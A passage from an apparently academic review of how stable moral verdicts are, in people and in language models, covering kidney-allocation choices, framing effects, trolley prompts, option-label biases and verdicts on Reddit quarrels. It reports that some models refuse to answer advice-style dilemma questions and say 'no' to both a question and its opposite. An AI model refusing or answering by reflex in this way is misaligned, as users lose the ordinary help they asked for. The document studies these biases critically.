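Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one comparison, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. After each choice, a window showed them which patient was about to receive the kidney and let them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated comparisons, so they apparently meant each choice when they made it, even if it contradicted their other choices.

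### A settled view of what matters

Contradictory choices can still come from a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues described each participant with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that a person gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features for each patient, and tends to favour the patient with the higher total. If *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities of choosing each patient, *w*ᵢ is the weight on feature *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values for it, then

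log(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

When the sum on the right is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. She chooses Patient A 73% of the time when the sum is 1, about 88% when it is 2, and about 98% when it is 4. The weights are the same throughout, so someone whose view of what matters never changes will still contradict herself when the sum is near 0.

The data fit this picture reasonably well. On the controversial comparisons, people answered more consistently when the model put the two patients further apart for them, with a correlation of 0.43. This result is partly circular, because the model learned people's weights partly from the repeated comparisons, and a person who splits evenly on a comparison will make it look like a close call. But Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights only from comparisons that were not repeated, and their 404 participants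 also answered less consistently on choices that the model rated as difficult.

If this explanation is right, a model that predicts one person's verdicts should learn her weights. It could then show that she rates two patients almost equally, which is more informative than showing only which one she happened to choose. The same approach might work for framing effects, if a word like "die" has a small effect that changes the verdict only when the options are already close.

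People's judgments about trolley cases may also have a stable part like this, since in the experiments Dabbagh discussed, their agreement that a death counts against pushing someone hardly depended on order or perspective. But someone can be certain that a death counts against an act and still be very uncertain *how much* it counts, which is what decides most hard cases.

The kidney experiments suggest that the weights people give their reasons are less stable than the reasons themselves. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of pairs, only slightly more than the 78% for models of two different people.

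These figures exaggerate the inconsistency, because each same-person model was trained on only one session, while the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. To measure how much disagreement comes from limited data, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models from different sessions with the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs, and agreement for real people was about 6 percentage points lower. Shifting weights could explain this gap, but so could steady weights with some randomness in the answers, since the simulated participants' answers had none.

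Data from Keswani and colleagues offer a way to separate these explanations. Models of the same person agreed less the more time had passed between sessions. Pure randomness would have the same effect after two days as after ten, so this suggests that some people's weights drift. However, the correlation between time and agreement was weak, at −0.12.

They also divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models:

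| Answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 |

The idea that a settled view lies beneath unstable verdicts best fits the 55 people whose answers varied while their models stayed much the same. It is least convincing for the 153 who were unstable on both measures, because they kept changing how much importance they gave each feature. Most people with unstable answers also had unstable models. But we can't tell from these numbers how many people lack a settled view, because dividing at the median guarantees that about half the participants count as unstable on each measure.

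Those people are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on each participant's choices, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. In most of their tests, errors for the unstable group increased with time since training.

Drift isn't necessarily a defect. The participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought, or perhaps because they were tired and looking for a shortcut. A predictor should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

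### Whether this makes moral judgment unreliable

Demaree-Cotton sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against trusting unsupported moral *intuitions*, the moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing affects intuitions in many circumstances, that intuitions are unreliable when it does, and that people ought to know this. He concludes that an intuition needs independent support in those circumstances.

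Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable beliefs need support, but argues that intuitions can be subject to framing effects and still be reliable. Eyesight is subject to illusions, and people are still justified in believing most of what they see. Reliability depends on how likely it is that the frame determined the verdict, meaning that the person would have given a contradictory verdict if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong calls the probability of error large but doesn't estimate it.

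Demaree-Cotton estimates the chance that order determined a person's judgment from the difference between groups. In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man called Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants read versions in which the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the version with strangers came first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers, and when the version with friends came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference a 22% chance that order determined a given person's judgment and a 78% chance that it didn't.

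She repeats this for 30 statistically significant effects and finds that, on average, 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error, well above the 20% chance that framing determined the verdict. She admits that her intuition that 80% is good enough isn't very strong, but thinks Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that 80% is too low.

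McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the calculation because the difference between two groups shows only the *net* change, in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In the car experiment, between 22% and 46% of people might have answered differently in the other order. So 80% is the most that could have stayed the same, although Demaree-Cotton treats it as an estimate. The results for "you" and "Jim" show that opposite shifts are a real possibility.

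The calculation also leaves out randomness. Suppose that everyone has a 60% chance of saying "wrong" under one frame and a 40% chance under the other, and that each answer is independent. The groups would differ by only 20 points, but 52% of people would give different answers to the two versions. Since 48% would change their answer even if the frame stayed the same, it would be misleading to blame framing for the whole 52%, though less misleading than inferring from the 20-point difference that 80% of these judgments are stable.

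A verdict that stays the same across frames can still be wrong. Suppose that 20% of people would switch verdicts with the frame, that each frame is equally common and that the case has a correct verdict. The switchers are then wrong half the time, which makes 10% of all judgments wrong. The other 80% of people could all be right or all be wrong, so between 10% and 90% of all judgments are correct. This is consistent with Demaree-Cotton's claim, because she argues only that framing effects fail to show that intuitions are unreliable. Showing that they are reliable requires a different kind of evidence.

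Demaree-Cotton's choice of experiments raises her average in some ways and lowers it in others. She left out the disease problem, whose 50-point difference would have lowered the figure. But she averaged only statistically significant effects, and McDonald and colleagues' correction suggests that published framing effects are too large. Researchers also tend to study dilemmas, about which people are less sure than they are about ordinary wrongs. Framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes outside morality, and Demaree-Cotton expects the same of everyday moral beliefs.

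That expectation is plausible for something like the wrongness of torturing a child. People's near-perfect consistency on the easy kidney comparisons also supports it, although nobody tested those comparisons with loaded wording. The evidence is less encouraging for hard cases on which people only say they have a stable opinion, since the philosophers who said so in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment were no more resistant than the others.

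Ordinary life may also expose people to several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry and replies that nobody had tested how frames combine. They might cancel out as easily as add up.

A moral verdict can change in strength without reversing. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. Philosophers often have to decide which of two conflicting intuitions to give up, and order or wording can affect that decision if it changes how strong each intuition feels. A predictor that reports *how* wrong people think an act is would have the same problem.

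McDonald and colleagues point out that how much instability is acceptable depends on what the verdict is for. An 80% chance that a judgment would stay the same if the question were reworded may be good enough for a classroom discussion of the trolley problem, but a patient waiting for a kidney could reasonably ask for a higher one.

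## Whether a language model's judgment moves or only its answer

In March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when Himmelreich asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. In a person, a shift that large would suggest no settled view of the case. A model's answer also depends on things that have little to do with the case, such as safety training that makes it refuse to advise, or a tendency to print "no" after a question. A developer who wants to use a model's verdicts needs to know whether a new frame changed the model's judgment of the case or only its way of answering.

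### Refusals that look like verdicts

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found that GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it. To check their claim, Himmelreich sent that prompt and three variations to four OpenAI models, 100 times each. The table shows GPT-4o's answers about Switch, and the answers about Footbridge from o3-mini, another reasoning model.

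| Prompt | GPT-4o says pull | GPT-4o refuses or gives no clear answer | o3-mini says push | o3-mini refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dilemma, asks "Should I?" | 14% | 69% | 2% | 86% |
| Same, but with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 72% | 2% | 52% |
| Describes the dilemma, asks "Should I?" | 100% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Names the dilemma, asks if the act is permissible | 99% | 1% at most | 53% | 0% |

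Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14% to safety refusals, which he thinks the request for advice triggers. Refusals matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. On the original prompt, GPT-4o gave 31 clear answers, and 17 of them were no. If refusals had only hidden a near-universal yes, nearly all 31 should have been yes. Asking for advice also isn't enough to cause refusals, because they disappeared when Himmelreich described the dilemma and still asked "Should I pull the lever?"

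The refusal explanation fits o3-mini even worse under the same check. On the original Footbridge prompt, o3-mini answered yes twice and no 12 times. Once the prompt described the case, it answered yes 71% of the time. If refusals had been hiding that tendency, about 10 of the 14 original answers should have been yes. Either the description changed the verdict, or the occasions when o3-mini doesn't refuse are unrepresentative.

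GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man in Footbridge, and it said no at least 97% of the time on every version of the prompt. People's ratings of Footbridge were also much steadier than their ratings of Switch. But a model can give a stable answer without having a stable judgment. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first, said yes to pulling the lever in Switch at least 88% of the time on all four prompts, and it kept saying yes when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

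When the Switch dilemma was described in full, all four models said yes to pulling the lever at least 94% of the time. The gap that Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported for Switch is therefore due more to their prompt than to reasoning. Part of the gap remains for Footbridge, since the two reasoning models sometimes agreed to push the man when given the full description, while the other two never did.

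### The same prompt on another day

GPT-4o's 14% was down from 30% nine days earlier and from the 41.5% that Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had obtained before that, all with the same prompt and the same version of the model. Chance can't plausibly explain drops that large. Outright refusals rose over the same three measurements, from 1.7% to 13.7% to 21%, which fits Himmelreich's suggestion that OpenAI had changed safety filters that run outside the model. He couldn't check this because he hadn't recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the system behind each answer.

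Huang found a similar drift in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over seven weeks, the effect of option order roughly halved, and the model began refusing two vet dilemmas it had previously answered. Yet the gap between its answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" stayed the same to three decimal places. Other models hardly drifted. When Huang resent identical prompts two to four weeks later, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated at least 97% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna repeated only 86% within two weeks, though Huang thinks this is ordinary variation between repeated runs.

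A researcher who tests one frame on Monday and another the following week could mistake drift for a framing effect. The researcher can easily guard against this by sending the frames in mixed order on the same day and repeating some of the first prompts at the end.

### "No" to both questions

Moral questions are usually about whether to do something, so "no" usually means leaving things as they are. On such questions, a model biased toward inaction and a model biased toward the word "no" will give the same answers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated the two biases by rewording questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped while the physical action stayed the same.

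The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* describes a first study in which Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and they endorsed inaction more often than people when a moral rule conflicted with the best overall consequences. The second study, which had 490 participants, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while people did not.

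404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to say no when asked whether they would leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they would stay on the call rather than help. The first answer implies staying on the call and the second implies leaving it, so at least one of them doesn't express a decision about what to do.

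PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the bias was strong in more ordinary situations as well as in extreme dilemmas, and that people again didn't show it. The bias probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, since, according to PsyPost, the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had it and the version without that training did not.

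In Huang's later data, which used pairs of opposite questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both by 86 percentage points. The difference for Haiku 4.5 was 58 points. The bias can be this large, so a single answer to one such question reveals almost nothing about what either model thinks of the case.

### Changing the labels on the options

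Even the names of the options can change a model's answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested this with cases from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. An earlier study by Takemoto had given language models such choices and inferred preferences from patterns in their answers, for example whether they favour the young over the old.

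Oh and Demberg found that an accidental imbalance in the cases Takemoto's program generated could by itself produce apparent moral preferences. In about three-quarters of the relevant pairs, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing more people rather than fewer, pets over humans, and the old over the young. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor sparing more people and to prefer pets to humans. Llama 2, a small model from Meta, chose "Case 1" more often than "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

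They then generated balanced cases and tested four models on them, using 16 versions of the prompt. Renaming the options changed 53% of Llama 2's answers and 20% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four. Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.61% of the cases, and each of the other three did so for at most 1.28%.

Requiring all 16 answers to match is a strict test, because a model that randomly departs from its usual answer 10% of the time would pass only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The individual changes are more informative. Putting double bars around parts of the prompt changed 11% of Llama 3.1's answers. That figure includes random variation between repeated runs, so the variation there was about 11% at most. Swapping the cases' labels changed 37% of answers, too many for variation of that size to explain.

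Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about dilemmas. Part of their evidence is that the models understood the instructions, since they did well on every version of the prompt when one option killed nobody. But people's choices about kidneys also became less consistent as the choices got harder, and this alone doesn't show that people can't weigh values. A label with no moral content also shifted the models' answers in one direction, which is stronger evidence for Oh and Demberg's conclusion.

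### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

These experiments show that a model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the case, but they don't show which part of the question causes the change. Huang tried to measure separately how much the verdict, the word and its printed position each affect the answer, using 1.35 million requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Counting different reasoning settings for the same model separately, there were 23 configurations.

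Nearly all of the 20 dilemmas come word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each offers a choice between an action based on weighing good and bad consequences and one that follows a moral rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about the vet.

Huang first varied the verb, asking either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" about the same course. A judge who treats these as opposites will say "yes" to exactly one of them, and so half the time overall. Huang's scale for any pull on the answers runs from −1 to +1, where 0 is no pull. On that scale,

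share of "yes" answers = (1 + pull) / 2

Huang then varied which word the prompt listed first. Let *d*₁ be the pull toward "yes" when the prompt says "yes or no", and *d*₂ the pull when it says "no or yes". A preference for a word keeps its direction when the order changes, while a preference for a place on the page reverses. So

word pull = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

position pull = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 4.5 had a *d*₁ of −0.91, so it answered "yes" only about 5% of the time. The word pull was −0.70 and the position pull −0.21, which puts *d*₂ at about −0.48, or 26% "yes". Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose the word "no" and also whichever word came last, so both tendencies favored "no" when the wording was "yes or no" but partly cancelled when it was "no or yes".

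A model might answer "no" because it favors that word or because it favors rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these explanations, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "A for yes or B for no", and independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order, which produced eight versions of each question. Any preference for a letter or a position cancels out across the eight versions, so a model that still gives the affirmative verdict more than half the time must be biased toward the verdict itself.

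### Two models with opposite problems

The table gives the pulls for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and for Claude Opus 5, the model that reasoning cleaned up most thoroughly.

| Model and reasoning | Pull toward "yes" with "yes or no" | From the word | From the position | Pull toward the affirmative verdict with A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
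| Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

When the answers were labeled "A" and "B" instead of "yes" and "no", Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for either verdict, so its very strong preference for "no" had almost nothing to do with rejecting anything. However, it favored the label "B" by 0.40. These figures rest on incomplete data because many of its answers didn't follow the required format. Only 43% of the sets of yes/no questions were complete, and the A/B result covers 11 dilemmas.

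Luna has the reverse problem. An auditor who asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" and compared the answers would find almost nothing wrong and rank it among the best models in the study. But when Luna answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent judge, because it approved of a course and then also opposed it. The result held for all five pairs of labels that Huang varied in this way, including numerals and Chinese words, and at all three levels of reasoning.

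It is puzzling that this pull vanishes when the labels are the ordinary words "yes" and "no". The word "no" may pull Luna in the opposite direction by about the same amount. But Luna leaned toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", which doesn't suggest a general bias toward negative words.

The pull may also come partly from how Huang asked the question. In a test reported in the paper's supplement, Huang replaced the whole question with its opposite, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. Neither lower figure is distinguishable from zero. But a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. Luna's answers are biased under both methods, but the kind of bias depends on how the researcher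 constructs the opposite question.

After correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations had a bias of at least 0.05. Newer models weren't consistently less biased than older ones. A developer therefore can't discount "no" answers by a standard amount or assume that the next release will fix the problem.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases, cutting Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" from 0.91 to 0.22 and Opus 5's from 0.32 to 0.04. But the effect varied by bias. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the last option but kept its preference for "no". Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22 as reasoning increased, but its yes/no contrast hardly changed, so that contrast alone would not have shown the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 and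 then fell to 0.11.

Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. With reasoning set to low, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests, and Luna produced none on 60.5%. Under a setting that allowed up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. If a study relies on the settings alone to compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning", the model may have answered without reasoning in both conditions.

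For a verdict predictor, these results favour letting a model reason before it answers, but they don't show that its verdicts become more correct. Reasoning weakens the pull of the word "no" and could introduce other sources of error. Himmelreich's results suggest some caution, since the two models that reasoned gave steady verdicts on Switch but varied more than the others on Footbridge.

### Asking without a yes or a no

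Because the yes/no answer format may cause the instability, Huang tried two ways of doing without it. In one, the models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. The rating of the cost–benefit course minus the rating of the other gives a stance between −1 and +1. Stances from different versions of the scale were typically within about 0.14 of each other, whereas the yes/no format produced pulls of up to 0.91.

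In the other, the models wrote in their own words what they would do, and a separate model recorded which course they had chosen. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and disagreed only about whether a response had made a choice at all.

Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the responses. At least one of the prompts began "You must decide", so this figure may not mean that the models had a settled view of nearly every dilemma. Responses to an instruction to pick an answer can't teach a predictor to recognise cases with no settled answer.

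The ratings and the written decisions agreed well. Huang computed the correlation between them across the dilemmas for each configuration. The median was 0.87, and the lowest was 0.77, for Luna without reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that something stable underlies answers given in different formats, since a rating out of 10 and a written decision share no words or positions that could bias both in the same way.

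High agreement between a model's ratings and its written decisions could reflect a sense, shared by most models, of which sacrifices are easier to accept, more than a view that belongs to that model. A correlation of 0.87 means that the ratings and decisions share about 75% of their variation across dilemmas (0.87² ≈ 0.75), but the ratings of two different configurations typically share about 70%. Most of the models rank these dilemmas in much the same order, perhaps because some of the sacrifices are plainly easier to accept than others. One model's ratings might therefore predict another's written decisions almost as well as they predict its own.

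Google's Gemini 3 Flash is a better test because its ratings differed from those of the other models. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance on the sacrifice was +0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. Its ratings shared only about 20% of their variation with those of other configurations, but about 64% with its own written decisions. An accident of the rating scale couldn't easily produce that combination. Huang also read some of the raw responses and found arguments for the sacrifice followed by a high rating.

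The same model also provides the strongest evidence that the judgment itself moves. Huang had collected an earlier batch of its ratings through a program that silently adds its own text, unrelated to the dilemmas, to each request. The stances in that batch differed from the later ones by 0.34 on average, and the two sets correlated at only 0.70. Some of the difference may be drift, since the batches came from different dates. Either way, a stance can agree across formats on one occasion and still change under different conditions.

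A correlation also doesn't detect a shift that affects every dilemma equally. If a model became 0.2 more favourable to the cost–benefit course on all of them, the correlation would still be perfect, but the verdict would reverse wherever the first stance had been slightly negative. Huang's results contain shifts of about this size. Replacing the whole question instead of just the verb moved the average stance from −0.24 to −0.02 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.14 to +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause of both shifts is that the models said "no" to almost everything under the new questions, which pulls any balanced figure toward zero and makes it less reliable the larger the bias it has to cancel.

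Averaging can also create a ranking that no individual set of answers contains, as it did in *Do large language models rank moral values?* The researchers read each answer's probability directly from the models instead of sampling answers, so random sampling variation can't explain the reversals they found when the order changed. Only eight of their 60 sets had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time, and GPT-5.2 accounted for six of those eight. Huang's stance is less exposed to this averaging problem because it concerns one dilemma at a time, but the problem would arise if someone combined the stances into a claim about what a model values in general.

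A single estimate of the model's judgment is easier to defend for labels, word order and the choice between "yes" and "no" than it was for the disease problem. These frames carry no information about the case, and answers in formats without them agree reasonably well about which dilemmas favour the cost–benefit course. Asking in several formats, or letting the model write freely, is a better way to get this estimate than repeating the same question. In Huang's rating data, noise between repeats typically explained only about 10% of the variation between versions of the question, so 100 more answers to one version would mostly reproduce its bias.

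### Twenty stories, each with one text

Huang asked the models to rate the options, answer yes or no, or write a paragraph, but always gave them exactly the same account of each dilemma. All the answer formats could therefore agree on a verdict that depended on how the dilemma was described.

The disease problem shows how this could happen. Suppose a model picks the safe programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. A researcher who used only the "saved" text would find that the model's ratings, its yes/no answers once balanced, and its written decisions all favoured the safe programme. Another who used only the "die" text would find equally good agreement on the gamble. Both would report a stable stance, with no sign that the other wording reverses it.

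Himmelreich's Footbridge results suggest this is a practical worry. He used the same question, "Should I push?", in two prompts, one that named the case and one that described it. o3-mini answered yes 2% of the time when the case was named and 71% when it was described. Some of that change came from refusals, but the clear answers changed too.

New stories alone don't solve the problem. Huang used Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten others. The predictions were close on average but poor for individual dilemmas. The average word pull was −0.49, compared with a predicted −0.44, and the average position pull was −0.32, compared with a predicted −0.37. The test shows that a preference for "no" carries over to unfamiliar material, but each of the ten dilemmas again had only one text.

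The models' training data may also have included the original dilemmas or discussions of them. A model that has learned the usual response to a well-known story could give it in every format without weighing the case, then stop giving it when the names and details changed. To distinguish a stable judgment of the case from a stable reaction to the text, researchers would need to test several versions of each story, with the same facts but a different narrator or emphasis, in every answer format.

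## How perspective and task instructions change verdicts on everyday conflicts

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel they were part of, and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. They then asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) to judge every version. This produced 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts and 35,268 on the originals.

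The models chose between five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information. Each model judged the original post three times. A verdict on a rewritten post counts as a flip if it differs from that model's most common verdict on the original.

### Eleven versions of the same quarrel

Three of the rewrites are surface edits, which delete a background sentence, change a trivial detail such as the time of day, or add an irrelevant remark. Two are point-of-view rewrites. One tells the story in the third person and calls the narrator "the main person", while the other keeps the first person but removes the forum's slang and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The remaining six are persuasion cues, which add a line meant to push blame toward the narrator ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") or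 away from them ("Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing").

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. One reviewer flagged unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, but their rate of agreement implies that only one rewrite was on both lists. Some rewrites therefore probably changed more than intended, and it is hard to say how many.

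The table shows how often each kind of rewrite flipped a verdict. The last column shows how often a model's three verdicts on the original post were not all the same.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Original, not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
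| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably do change a few verdicts beyond what repeat noise explains. The edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and repeat noise was 8.3%, but comparing these figures directly slightly understates the effect of the edits. The repeat figure is based on three answers, which have more chances to disagree than two. When one answer out of three differs, two picked at random disagree two-thirds of the time, so the comparable figure for repeat noise is about 5.5%. For GPT-4.1 it is under 3%.

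Point-of-view rewrites flipped far more verdicts than noise between repeated runs can explain, but perspective may not be the main reason. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person version 21.3%. Forum posts are already in the first person, so the first-person version hardly changes the point of view. But it removes the forum's vocabulary, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions to match. The new instructions didn't mention the forum or ask whether the poster was "the asshole", and they replaced the forum's abbreviations with labels such as "At_Fault". Much of the average flip rate of 24.3% may therefore come from the new vocabulary and labels. Moving to a third-person narrator seems to add about 6 percentage points, although the two versions may have flipped different posts. A cleaner test would use the same instructions and labels for every version.

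Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also worry that models sound more authoritative about third-person stories. They counted confident words such as "clearly" and subtracted hedges such as "perhaps", and the result was higher for third-person stories by 0.082 per 100 words. Few users would notice this difference, since the explanations average about 90 words and it amounts to one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 or so explanations.

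Persuasion cues flipped only slightly more verdicts than surface edits did, but more of the flips went in the same direction. Adding that other people blamed the narrator shifted verdicts toward blame by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any cue. Having the narrator insist on their innocence backfired, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 points.

### The caffeinated tea

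One post shows how a single line can have this effect. A man has often seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her, and she feels judged. Three of the four models returned the verdict that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

Gemini then replaced the man's closing question, whether he was wrong to question her decision, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The change was meant to help him, but three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

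The man did the same thing in both versions. The models had to decide whether he was at fault in the quarrel, and how he felt afterwards has little bearing on that. The new ending suggests that he is less willing to see his girlfriend's side, and a reader could fairly think less of him. The edit also removed the question in which he doubted himself, and this may have changed the verdict as much as the added line did.

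A flip like this matters more to the person asking than one from "no one" to "the other person", because it changes whether they should apologise. Across all the rewrites, 58% of flips, or about 7% of all verdicts on rewritten posts, changed whether the narrator was to blame, alone or with everyone else.

### Which verdicts flip

Verdicts that blamed the other person flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator, 50.6% for those that blamed everyone and 54.0% for those that blamed no one.

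The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva elsewhere give 30.2% for "no one at fault", and the four rates don't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. Of the verdicts on the originals, 55.6% blamed the other person. If all the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%.

A developer might hope to find fragile verdicts without rewriting anything, by asking about the original post many times and seeing how much the answers vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried this on 200 posts, with 15 answers from each model. They measured the spread of the answers with *normalised entropy*:

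NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers that give verdict *k*, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. If ten answers give one verdict and five give another, it is 0.40.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated the spread from 14 answers and counted flips against the fifteenth, so that one odd answer couldn't inflate both the spread and the flip rate. The correlation between spread and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Varied answers predict flips, but a developer who relied on them would miss many.

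Part of this correlation is repeat noise. When a model splits its answers ten to five, two of them will disagree 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% of the time even if nobody rewrites the post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's fitted curves predict a flip rate of 35–55% for such posts, so rewriting may add nothing. At a spread of 0.05, repeated answers disagree only about 3% of the time, but the predicted flip rate is still 15–25%. These figures are rough and look high next to the overall rate of 12.4%, but they suggest that rewriting most clearly affects verdicts that look settled when a developer only repeats the question.

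### Changing the task and leaving the story alone

In the standard version of the task, the model receives the instructions and the story together, gives a verdict and then explains it in a paragraph. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three alternatives. In one, the model gave its explanation before its verdict. In another, the instructions went into the system message, the part of a request where developers put standing instructions, while the story stayed in the user's message. In the third, the model received only the story, with no set format for its reply, and a separate model inferred a verdict from what it wrote.

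The table shows how often each change flipped the verdict on posts in their original wording.

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Each model judged only 100 posts, so a single figure could be off by up to 10 points. GPT-4.1 still stands out because moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, even though it was the most consistent of the four models when it received the same request again. The instructions in the system message were also shorter and worded slightly differently, so their position may not be the only cause. But neither the position nor the wording contains any information about the quarrel.

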